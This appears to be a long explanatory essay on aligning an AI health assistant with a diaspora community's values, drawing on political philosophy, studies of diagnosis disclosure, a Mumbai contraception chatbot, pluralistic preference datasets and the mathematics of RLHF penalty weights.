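Responding to an earlier version of the theory in 1992, Chandran Kukathas objected that it protects minorities only if they become liberal. In his view, a group's authority comes from its members' willingness to stay, so the freedom that matters most is the freedom to leave. The objection is serious because many people value communities that discourage dissent. His emphasis on leaving also seems to suit software, since a member who dislikes the assistant can open another chatbot in seconds, but she will do so only if she knows that the assistant has left something out. Under Kukathas's argument, the association therefore has some freedom to restrict what its assistant covers, as long as it does not conceal the restriction.

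In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that when a state gives rights to a cultural group, it tends to strengthen the group's older men, because they are mostly the ones who negotiate for it. Cultures regulate home life most closely, she wrote, and many of their rules about marriage, sex and children give men control over women. Kymlicka's test catches formal penalties, but much of this control happens in private, with no written rule to object to. In one of her examples, France quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives during the 1980s. Reporters eventually interviewed the wives, who said they had barely tolerated polygamy in Africa and found it unbearable in France.

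Okin added that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture changed or died out. Critics replied that she compared minority cultures at their worst with liberal societies' ideals, and that she underrated women who value their traditions and fight to change them from within. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar argued in 2001 that making women choose between their culture and their rights fails everyone who wants both. Kymlicka accepted that oppression at home counts as an internal restriction. These replies are reasons not to hope that a culture disappears, but they don't undermine Okin's practical demand that negotiators hear from women, especially young women. The association can do this by consulting them without their relatives in the room.

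In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), Anne Phillips argued that both sides of the debate over multiculturalism treated cultures as if they had clear boundaries and determined what their members did. She noted that observers attribute a minority woman's choice to her culture but assume a majority woman has reasons for hers. Phillips would keep multicultural policies but let individuals, rather than groups, make claims under them. A patient could then ask for a female doctor because it matters to her, without any community leader gaining power over anyone else.

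Phillips's proposal works best where each person can have a different answer without interfering with anyone else's, but people can have some goods only together. One member alone cannot keep a minority language in use in the city's clinics, and if the association can afford only one dialect for its audio version, somebody must choose it for everyone. The association can therefore test each decision by asking whether members could choose differently without interfering with one another. The board has to choose the dialect, but one member can hear her diagnosis while another leaves that to her son.

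### Telling the patient or the family

Clinicians have long disagreed about whether to give a grave diagnosis to the patient or to the family. Relatives who ask a doctor not to tell the patient often want to spare her despair, and they may see illness as the whole family's burden. The case for telling the patient is that she has to consent to treatment, may have affairs to settle, and may realise that everyone around her is pretending.

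The preference for telling patients they have cancer is not a fixed trait of Western culture, though people often describe the disagreement over it as a conflict between Western and non-Western values. In a 1961 survey of American doctors, 90 per cent of respondents preferred not to tell patients. When researchers repeated the questionnaire in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them.

Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published the best-known comparison of patients' views in 1995. They surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four groups.

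| Group | Patient should hear a diagnosis of metastatic cancer | Patient should hear that the illness is terminal | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

The groups differ a great deal, but no rule based on ethnicity would work. If doctors told only the families of Korean American patients, they would go against the views of 94 of the 200 Korean Americans. Telling every patient would go against the views of up to 106 Korean Americans and 26 European Americans.

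The columns also show that some respondents separated hearing the diagnosis from deciding about life support. Among Korean Americans, 47 per cent thought the patient should hear the diagnosis and 28 per cent thought the patient should decide about life support, so at least 19 per cent must have wanted the patient to know but someone else to decide. Among European Americans the figure is at least 22 per cent.

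The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1993 that doctors should *offer* the truth, letting patients learn as much as they want. A clinician can ask the mother whether she wants to hear her results herself, in how much detail, who else should hear them, and who should make decisions about treatment. If she wants her daughter to handle everything, the clinician talks to the daughter, and the family decides because the mother asked it to. She can change her mind later. If she wants to know everything, the clinician tells her, even if her relatives have asked for silence. In Kymlicka's terms, the family imposes an internal restriction only if it decides without asking her.

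Some families say they already know what the patient would want. A 2006 review of 16 studies found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time. Those choices were mostly hypothetical and did not concern disclosure, but surrogates were wrong about a third of the time, which is a good reason to ask the patient.

Asking can do harm. Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes reported in 1995 that many of the Navajo people they interviewed believed speaking of a bad outcome could help bring it about. A patient may also guess the diagnosis from the question. Clinicians can reduce both problems by asking every patient in general terms at the first appointment, before there are any results. They should also ask in private, with a professional interpreter if necessary, because a mother may defer to her son if he is listening. If a patient can no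 longer understand the question, someone else has to decide, under whatever rules the law sets.

Asking patients is not neutral either. It gives them the first decision, which goes against the view of members who believe that nobody should put such a question to a sick parent. But under the two rival policies, clinicians override some patients without finding out what they want. The board can fairly publish its preference for family decisions and have the assistant explain it, so long as the mother can still choose otherwise.

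### A contraception chatbot in Mumbai

The Myna Mahila Foundation, a non-profit in Mumbai, built a reproductive health chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 for women in a poor migrant district. The chatbot translated questions from Hindi written in Roman letters into English, looked up medical documents, drafted an answer in the role of an experienced Indian gynaecologist, and replaced medical terms with local ones. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,118 questions and answers from women whom Myna paid to test the chatbot.

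One newly married woman wrote that she did not want to get pregnant yet but her family was pressuring her to have children, and she asked what to do. The chatbot described ways to prevent pregnancy.

In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of cultural insensitivity, saying that the chatbot gave "individualistic contraception advice that ignored family-centered decision-making". This goes further than the original study, in which Deva and colleagues faulted the chatbot for ignoring the pressure on the woman but did not say that it should have deferred to the people applying it. She had already said what she wanted, so leaving the decision to her family would have worked against her. Advice on how to talk to them or put them off would have helped.

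The critics are right that families affect whether women can use advice. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a study of maternal health chatbots, found that relatives often consented on a woman's behalf and influenced how she used the chatbot, and that many women had a phone only some of the time. It recommends designing for decisions that relatives help make. In focus groups for *Socheton* (2025), a reproductive health tool, participants objected when a health worker recommended menstrual cups. One feared that if anyone found out, the family would be unable to marry the girl off. The participants accepted that cups were good products, provided the family understood and approved.

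But some women need health advice that doesn't involve their families. Users of a menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) valued its privacy as a way to resist silence imposed at home, and one valued direct answers that contradicted her family's myths. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, wants its chatbot to fill the gap between doctors' advice and incorrect advice from relatives or social media. Hua and colleagues themselves cite research on women who use contraception secretly because a partner or relative opposes it. An assistant that told these women to involve their families could put them in danger.

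The timing of questions from Myna's testers also suggests that privacy mattered. They sent nearly 1,900 of the 2,118 questions between 6 a.m. and noon, which Deva and colleagues think may be when women had time alone. But some testing took place at Myna's centres, so the centres' hours may explain part of the pattern.

Myna wanted its chatbot to support women's control over their own health, but even a well-meant answer could undermine that control. When asked about women's role in family planning, the chatbot replied that it should be a shared decision in which both partners "participate and agree". This relieves women of sole responsibility for contraception, but taken literally it also lets any husband veto it. Deva and colleagues' own guidance carries a similar risk. They recommend that when medical advice conflicts with a community's practice, the chatbot encourage the user to see a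 community leader as well as a doctor. This may reassure a woman whose religion forbids surgery, but it could expose a woman who is hiding her contraceptive pills.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the assistant treats the family as part of a woman's circumstances, not as an authority over her. It can ask whether she shares a phone, who might object and what would happen if they did, and still leave the decision to her. Adopting this position means taking a side, as Myna did. It is unclear whether the testers agreed with it, because they rated nearly all the answers highly and never used the space for comments.

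### Separating values from facts

Whether a contraceptive works is a question of fact, which neither the woman nor her family can decide. Deva and colleagues propose that a chatbot leave harmless practices alone and answer harmful ones with evidence, without insulting the people who follow them. When one tester asked whether condoms cause HIV, the chatbot answered "yes" and then said that a condom is important every time to protect against HIV. The advice was sound, but a woman who believed that condoms cause HIV and read only the "yes" would have kept that belief.

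Some facts vary from place to place, and an assistant has to know the local ones, but they are not matters of opinion for a community to decide. A tester who asked about the proper age for first sex was told that the age of consent is usually between 16 and 18. In India it is 18. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), a later study of Myna's chatbot, includes a question about the law on breastfeeding in public, which the chatbot answered for India.

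Developers can apply the distinction when they select training data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) sorted 59 groups of survey questions to build a dataset of values. It kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure, and dropped the 18 about personal habits or how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. Family arguments mix values with factual claims. A relative who says that the news would kill the mother is predicting its effect and also expressing a wish to keep it from her. The assistant can respect the wish without confirming the prediction.

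Filtering out false claims may not be enough, because a model can also learn how a community reacts to claims it has never seen. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (Gerard, Chang and Volkova, 2025) tested this with Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram and with American conservatives and liberals on Twitter. One of the events it used was the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which came to light in April 2022.

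Gerard and colleagues first aligned small open models with each community. Some models received only an instruction, such as to be a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective. Others received further training on posts from before the event at Bucha. The researchers then suppressed each model's knowledge of the event. To do this, they compared its internal activity on 100 texts about Bucha with its activity on 100 texts about related events, found the components that responded most specifically to Bucha, and turned those almost off.

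Before the deletion, the model completed 92.3 per cent of 150 factual sentences about Bucha correctly. Afterwards it completed 1.3 per cent correctly, and when asked what happened there it described a castle in Austria. It still got 98 per cent of unrelated facts right. Indirect questions designed to recover the knowledge did so less than 5 per cent of the time.

Finally, Gerard and colleagues gave the models snippets about the event with identifying details removed, and another model sorted the replies by stance. Among Russian posts on Bucha, for instance, 66.5 per cent called the massacre staged and 28.6 per cent rejected it by citing officials or a lack of formal proof. The researchers compared the mix of stances in a model's replies, P, with the mix in the community's real posts, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

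JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The sums run over the stances. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no stance in common.

| Model | Russian bloggers on Bucha | Ukrainian bloggers on Bucha | Range over all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, knowledge intact | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Aligned by training, knowledge deleted | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 |
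| Aligned by a standing instruction, knowledge deleted | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Aligned with the opposing community, knowledge deleted | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Not aligned, knowledge deleted | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35–0.51 |

Deleting the knowledge made little difference to the aligned models, which still responded much as their community had, even to an event they could no longer identify.

Gerard and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment teaches a general way of handling uncertainty. The instructed models are weaker evidence, since an instruction to take a pro-Russian perspective already specifies which side to defend. The models trained on earlier posts also had examples of bloggers dismissing earlier accusations to draw on. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may also have missed some knowledge. They had not yet tested medical topics, and their models had at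 most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

For a developer, the danger is the same whichever explanation is right. About 95 per cent of the Russian posts denied a massacre that happened, so a model that fitted this community perfectly would deny it about as often, and a better score for community fit would mean more false answers. An assistant trained on a forum that distrusts vaccines might also cast doubt on a vaccine released after its training ended. This is another reason to take medical facts from shared sources. The developer should also ask the model about recent findings before and after alignment, and treat any change in its factual answers as a fault.

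### The limits that developers fix

The company that supplies the underlying model also sets limits. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a few hard constraints that apply whatever a customer wants, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Most of the document gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but these must not conflict with the constitution.

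OpenAI ranks its rules instead. In its 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, OpenAI says that neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, but that both can change a larger set of defaults. For example, a hard rule forbids the model to help someone build a bomb, but a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to "roast" them. OpenAI's stated aim in the October 2025 edition (*Model Spec*, 2025) is to maximise users' and developers' freedom as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI revises the document often, so the association should check the edition in force.

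Both companies leave most of an assistant's tone, subject matter and perspective open to customisation. Anthropic's constitution also sets a limit close to Kymlicka's rule against internal restrictions. An organisation that builds on Claude may narrow what Claude does, but may not turn it against its users. Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A congregation could therefore have its assistant decline to discuss contraception, but could not have it deny that contraception exists.

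Hard rules against weapons do not cover who should hear a diagnosis or whether a husband may veto his wife's use of the pill. A developer who starts from a model with downloadable weights can also remove many of the supplier's limits through further training. The association therefore needs to write its own limits into the contract, and the cases above suggest how to divide the decisions.

| Decision | Who may make it | Condition or reason |
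|---|---|---|
| Dialect, vocabulary and examples | Community | Members share one service, though each can ask for plainer wording |
| Whether outsiders may license the assistant or its data | Community | This protects the group without restricting a member's choices about her own life |
| Which subjects the assistant declines to discuss | Community | The assistant says that it is declining, and still gives safety information in an emergency |
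| The association's published view on breaking bad news | Community | The assistant presents it as the association's view, and members may reject it |
| How much a patient hears about her illness, and who decides on treatment | Individual | She may hand the decision to her family and take it back |
| Whether to use contraception, and who knows about it | Individual | Relatives' views are part of her circumstances and give them no veto |
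| Whether to follow a religious rule against surgery | Individual | The assistant explains the medical risks and the alternatives |
| Whether relatives or the board may read her conversations | Individual | She may be asking because she cannot ask at home |
| Drug doses, how HIV spreads, whether a massacre happened | Neither | Evidence settles these, whatever the community believes |
| The legal age of consent | Neither | The law of the place sets it, and people can campaign to change it |
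| Help with a bioweapons attack | Neither | The harm falls on people outside the community, and suppliers prohibit it |

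## Collecting a community's judgements and training a model on them

The diaspora association may choose its assistant's vocabulary, decide which subjects the assistant declines and publish a view on breaking bad news. To do this well, the association has to learn what its members think, and the developer has to train the model on the results. Members' opinions can be lost at either stage, because the questions may give people no way to express them, or the training may turn a narrow majority's answer into the only one the assistant gives.

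### What to ask members

The developer can ask about the mother's cancer in several ways. They can survey community members on whether families should decide together. They can also show members several answers the assistant might give the daughter and ask which is best, perhaps with a box for their reasons. The slowest way is to have somebody spend time with families, watch how they handle bad news, and ask what particular words and silences mean to them.

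The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called the result of such work "thick description". He contrasted a twitch with a wink. Both move the eyelid in the same way, so an observer who records only the movement cannot tell them apart. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want alignment projects to borrow this approach. They complain that developers use nationality, race or survey answers as a substitute for culture and keep gathering data without stating what a culturally fitting answer would look like.

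Suppose a son tells the doctor that his mother "doesn't need the details". He may want the doctor to hide the diagnosis from her, or she may already know it and have asked him to handle the conversations. Sons in both situations could tick "agree" on the survey item, and an assistant trained only on those answers would give both families the same advice.

Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must represent one limited cultural context, it must be able to give answers that go beyond surface facts, and each answer must respond to the cues in the user's message. Because the last condition depends on the conversation, they doubt that any general benchmark can show a model is aligned. Their paper is an argument, with no trial and no procedure for turning an ethnographer's notes into training data.

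| What members provide | What it captures | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | How opinion divides on a fixed question | Cheap, but members cannot challenge the wording, and their answers may not predict which advice they would like |
| Choices between answers | Reactions to the kind of text the assistant will produce | Takes more reading, and shows nothing about answers that are not on the list |
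| Written reasons | Whether a member dislikes the tone or the recommendation | Slower, harder to anonymise, and easier for people who write well |
| Thick description | What words and customs mean in a particular situation | Takes weeks of skilled work with a few families, and cannot show how common a view is |

The association can combine these methods. An ethnographer's work with a dozen families would help the developer write realistic answers, which a larger sample of members could then compare.

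### The Community Alignment study

The largest source of evidence on such comparisons is a project led by researchers at Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region.

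Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four short answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite ends of a scale of values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most sets of answers used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

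Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0 for the traditional or survival answer. They averaged each person's scores on each scale, leaving out requests where the person chose the default answer. They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared these answers with the balanced one and scored them the same way. In tests, its scores matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

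In all five countries, people's scores centred near the balanced answer and spread in every direction. Nearly all the models' English answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

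The other 59 per cent do not necessarily dislike what models write. Americans chose the default answer 61 per cent of the time, and even in India, where it was least popular, people chose it 35 per cent of the time, above the 25 per cent expected by chance.

The study probably also exaggerates how much people differ. About seven of each person's 20 requests concerned each of the two scales, and without the default choices, a typical American's score on a scale is an average of only about three choices. Such averages would vary widely even if everybody had the same leanings, whereas each model's average covers all the requests. The finding that models lean to one side is therefore more reliable than the finding that people are more varied. However, the 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lean differently.

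Despite the project's name, its "communities" are national samples. People's choices on everyday requests varied a great deal within each country but hardly at all between countries. The two scales do separate countries well in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride. But a developer who used that survey to predict how Indians and Americans differ in the help they want from a chatbot, for example with a wedding toast, would have been wrong.

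### Why similar answers hide a preference

Suppose the developer asks a model for four answers to the daughter, and all four advise her to tell her mother plainly. A community member who would leave the decision to the family picks the answer with the gentlest wording. The data then record that this member prefers one answer to the other three, but not that she objects to the advice they all give. Asking more members would not help, because it would only measure more precisely which of the four wordings members prefer.

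Developers usually get varied answers from a model by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Zhang and colleagues found that this varied the wording of the answers much more than the values they expressed. On average across models, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that expressed survival values.

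Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They asked the model once to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", instead of asking it the same question four separate times. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Traditional answers then appeared in 60 per cent of sets and survival answers in 53 per cent, although the instruction named no particular values.

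Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. They took about 6,000 opening messages from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations about values, and prepared three versions of the candidate answers. GPT-4o played a rater who always chose the answer closest to one value, such as the most traditional. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. For the larger Llama, trained with direct preference optimisation, the table shows how often the trained model's answer fitted the value better. Fifty per cent means training made no difference.

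| Value the rater favoured | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |

Adding 20 more models hardly helped, because they all tended to give similar answers, but using a single model with a better instruction helped a lot. The experiment involved no people, and GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the results. So it shows that a model can learn a consistent preference from training once the options differ, but not that people who hold those values would like the trained model.

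Negatively correlated sampling also depends on what the model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about many values but do not express them by default. It is less certain that models have learned the values of a small diaspora, and a model's four "diverse" answers may include stereotypes. The association should have members with different views write or correct some of the answers, and should let people reject the whole set. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants who disliked every answer describe a better one.

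They then used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 per cent include a written reason. They instructed raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

Recruiting a balanced group was hard even for Meta. Raters had to know enough English to read the instructions and give their reasons. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men. An association with many elderly members should expect similar problems. It also cannot rely on the dataset's ready-made questions for health advice, since Zhang and colleagues instructed the model that generated them to avoid physical and mental health.

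Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. The association would need about 370 randomly chosen members to estimate a 60/40 split in answers to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Paying each of them $28 for an hour would cost about $10,400. If the association asked only ten members, the less popular answer would get a majority about one time in six.

### How training treats disagreement

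Suppose answer A advises the daughter to speak to her mother first, answer B advises her to speak to her brothers and sisters first, and 60 per cent of members choose A. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

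To match the members' choices, the gap between the scores must be

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The same gap could arise because every member leans slightly towards A and sometimes chooses B, or because 60 per cent firmly support A and 40 per cent firmly support B. A reward model with one score per answer treats these cases alike. The developer can distinguish them only by collecting several judgements from each person and recording who made them. Community Alignment does this, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater.

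The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. A penalty for departing from the starting model keeps its text fluent and stops it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the trained model's probability, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution is

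π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, this means that

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(0.405 / β) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds before training are 1. With β = 1 they become 1.5, so the assistant gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the members' split. With β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the assistant gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

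| Penalty weight β | Share of A if the model starts at 50% | Share of A if the model starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 97% |

The last column shows why the starting model's habits matter. If it almost never gives the answer that most members prefer, a heavy penalty makes the trained model reflect that habit instead of the members' opinion. A light penalty lets training overcome the habit but nearly eliminates the minority's answer.

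Direct preference optimisation has the same theoretical optimum, and Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 for most of their training with that method. They had practical reasons to adjust the weights. One model started counting or repeating itself when the penalty was too light, and with another training method, some models ended up answering "no" to almost everything. But the weight that developers adjust to keep training stable also determines how much of a minority's opinion the trained model retains.

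No value of β solves the association's problem. Even if the model reproduces the 60/40 split exactly, the answer each person gets is left to chance. If the developer then sets the temperature to zero, every user gets A. The developer has to decide separately when the assistant should present both answers or ask the user.

With three answers, the result also depends on how the developer asks the question. The association's members split 50–30–20 between plain speaking, asking the mother first and a family decision. If they pick one of the three, plain speaking wins. Suppose instead that they compare the answers in pairs, that asking first is everyone else's second choice, and that the people who favour asking first split evenly between the other two. Asking first then ties with plain speaking 50–50, but it beats a family decision 80–20, while plain speaking beats a family decision only 65–35,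 so asking first gets the most votes across all the comparisons.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking first against plain speaking | 50–50 |
| Asking first against a family decision | 80–20 |
| Plain speaking against a family decision | 65–35 |

When every pair of answers comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest score to the answer with the most wins. Asking first has 130 wins, plain speaking 115 and a family decision 55. Training would therefore favour an answer that only 30 per cent of members put first. It may be a good compromise, but the developer should not describe it as what most members want.

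### Prompting or training

Prompting avoids these calculations and requires only a written policy or a description of the association's members. However, several studies have found that models match a group better after training on its judgements.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used existing Reddit votes as a record of each community's judgements. The study collected 75,000 comments from 15 communities, on subjects from personal finance to socialism, and tested whether models could tell the comments in each community's top 5 per cent by votes from those in the bottom 70 per cent. Models were scored on how often they ranked a popular comment above an unpopular one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

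The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when its prompt included a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Two much smaller models trained on the communities' votes scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the same information. Small text classifiers did best, averaging 0.74 when the researchers trained one for each community. With the simplest prompts, models missed more than 80 per cent of the popular comments. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes and swearing as low effort, even where the community enjoyed them.

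Goyal and colleagues conclude that communities need their own models. But the same type of classifier scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 communities together, so separate training added very little at best. Perhaps this is because each separate classifier had far less data. Votes are also an imperfect record of values, because early comments collect more votes and people tend to follow the crowd.

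Agarwal and colleagues built the dataset PLURAL from survey answers. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and gave a language model each person's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions. The model invented five situations in which someone asks for advice and, for each, wrote one reply that fitted the respondent's answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples, which the researchers used to train separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

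They compared each version's advice with its country's results in GLOBE, a separate study of the values of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3 per cent, which could be due to chance.

People chose the trained model's answers over the original's 72 per cent of the time in India and 71 per cent in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, too close to 50 to be sure of a difference. However, Agarwal and colleagues asked which answer was more typical of the country's values, not which one people would want, so an answer that exaggerated national traits might do well.

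The five trained versions also differed from one another much less than the countries did, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. When Agarwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred replies without comparing them with rejected ones, the figure rose to 30 per cent. The penalty for departing from the starting model may explain part of the difference, since all five versions began as the same Llama model and supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty. With either method, a model can move towards a community's values and still lose most of what distinguishes that community from others.

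These studies tested short descriptions, lists of scores and a few examples, on models less capable than current ones. They did not test a detailed policy like the one the association could write. If the assistant's instructions describe all three positions on breaking bad news, with the reasons for each, none of them can disappear in training. Training is more useful where members can recognise a good answer but cannot state a rule, as with tone or humour.

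### Separate modules and several views

If a single language model blurs the differences between communities, a developer can train a separate one for each. Modular Pluralism (Feng et al., 2024) does this using texts from each community, then averages the models' predictions to estimate how a whole population would answer a question.

*CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into a single model. It adds eight small adapters, which are sets of extra parameters, to a model that otherwise stays fixed. A component called a router takes the question and a description such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" and activates two of the eight. Examples from people with conflicting values can then train different adapters, so one group's examples do not undo what the model learned from another's.

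Sun and colleagues designed CuMA to prevent what they call mean collapse. If two groups' values form distant clusters and a model can represent only one cluster, its average error is smallest at a point between them, which fits neither group. Sun and colleagues prove this for a simple model with a single peak, but a real language model can represent several. The proof also assumes that groups differ from one another far more than members of the same group do. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for nationality, with a single peak in each country and almost no difference between countries.

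CuMA still performed better than the alternatives. The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey and raters' choices in Community Alignment.

| Method | Survey answers predicted | Community Alignment choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32% | 31% |
| Prompt describing the person | 35% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 46% | 50% |
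| Best adapters that ignore who is asking | 45% | 53% |
| CuMA | 51% | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from training of any kind, and separating people by profile added a few points. Even CuMA failed to predict 43 per cent of the raters' choices, so demographic profiles leave many of those choices unexplained. CuMA also needs a person's profile every time they ask a question. The association's members would have to tell a health assistant their age and religion, or the assistant would have to guess.

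A separate module for each community can also treat the community as having one outlook. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this without any training in *Demographic Pluralism*. For any survey question and country, their method divides people by age and gender, and a language model adds education, religion or ethnicity if they are relevant to the question. For each combination of these attributes, the model writes several different views and predicts how someone with each view would answer. The method then averages the predictions.

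Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,088 survey questions from 131 countries. Its predictions were between 8.4 and 26.4 per cent closer to the real results than Modular Pluralism's. Allowing for disagreement within a group made the predictions more accurate. On the questions with individual responses, when the model wrote only one view per group, the average distance from the real country results rose from 0.21 to 0.31, where 0 is a perfect match. For the smaller demographic groups, it rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

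The method worked best when it gave every group equal weight regardless of size, because its predictions for larger groups tended to be worse. This is a reason to doubt that it reproduces a population's actual makeup. The views also come from a model and may be stereotypes. Wu and colleagues warn against using the results in place of surveys or consultation. The association could use them to find questions on which its members are likely to disagree, and then ask the members.

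### Consent and control over the data

Much of this research uses judgements that people gave for another purpose. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose online writing is used to train language models don't know this and never agreed to it. Goyal and colleagues followed Reddit's terms, removed usernames and left out deleted comments. But people wrote those comments in 2016 and 2017, and few can have expected them to be used to train a model on their community's values.

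PLURAL goes further and attributes statements to people who never made them. A model used each respondent's survey answers to generate more than 200 situations and replies that the respondent never saw. If someone told the interviewer that bribery can be justified, PLURAL contains arguments for bribery based on that answer. Agarwal and colleagues include such arguments deliberately, to avoid imposing their own values on the data. We can't tell from a respondent's consent to an interview whether they would accept this use of their answers or be appalled by it.

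The association can ask its members directly, and should ask about each use separately. A member may let the developer test the assistant against her answers but not train a model on them, publish them or license them to another company. The consent form should also say whether the company that supplies the underlying model may keep what she writes.

Removing names offers little protection in a small community. If the dataset records five age bands, two sexes, ten districts and twenty occupations, there are 2,000 possible combinations for 20,000 members, an average of ten people each. Many combinations will fit only one person. Written reasons reveal even more, because a member who explains her views on bad news may describe her father's death. Meta told its raters to leave out personal details and then published the dataset, but the association has little reason to publish its members' answers.

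The choice of method affects how easily members can change or withdraw their answers. The developer can remove a sentence from the assistant's instructions in minutes. Once a model has trained on a member's answers, deleting her record does not remove its influence, and the reliable remedy is to retrain without it. Retraining is affordable for a small adapter but not for a large model. The association should therefore keep the original records and note which version of the assistant used them. Its contract should require the developer to retrain at fixed intervals without the answers of anyone who has withdrawn.

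## Answering one member of the community

The association's assistant answers one person at a time, however carefully the association collects its members' judgements. When the daughter asks whether to tell her mother about the cancer, the developer may already know how many members favour telling the mother plainly, asking her first, or deciding as a family. Those figures don't show what this daughter thinks or what her mother wants. Doctors and nurses have the same problem with any patient from a group they have read about.

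### Cultural humility

*Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a nurse caring for a middle-aged Latina a few hours after surgery. A Latino doctor heard the patient moaning and remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express pain. The doctor struggled to influence her view.

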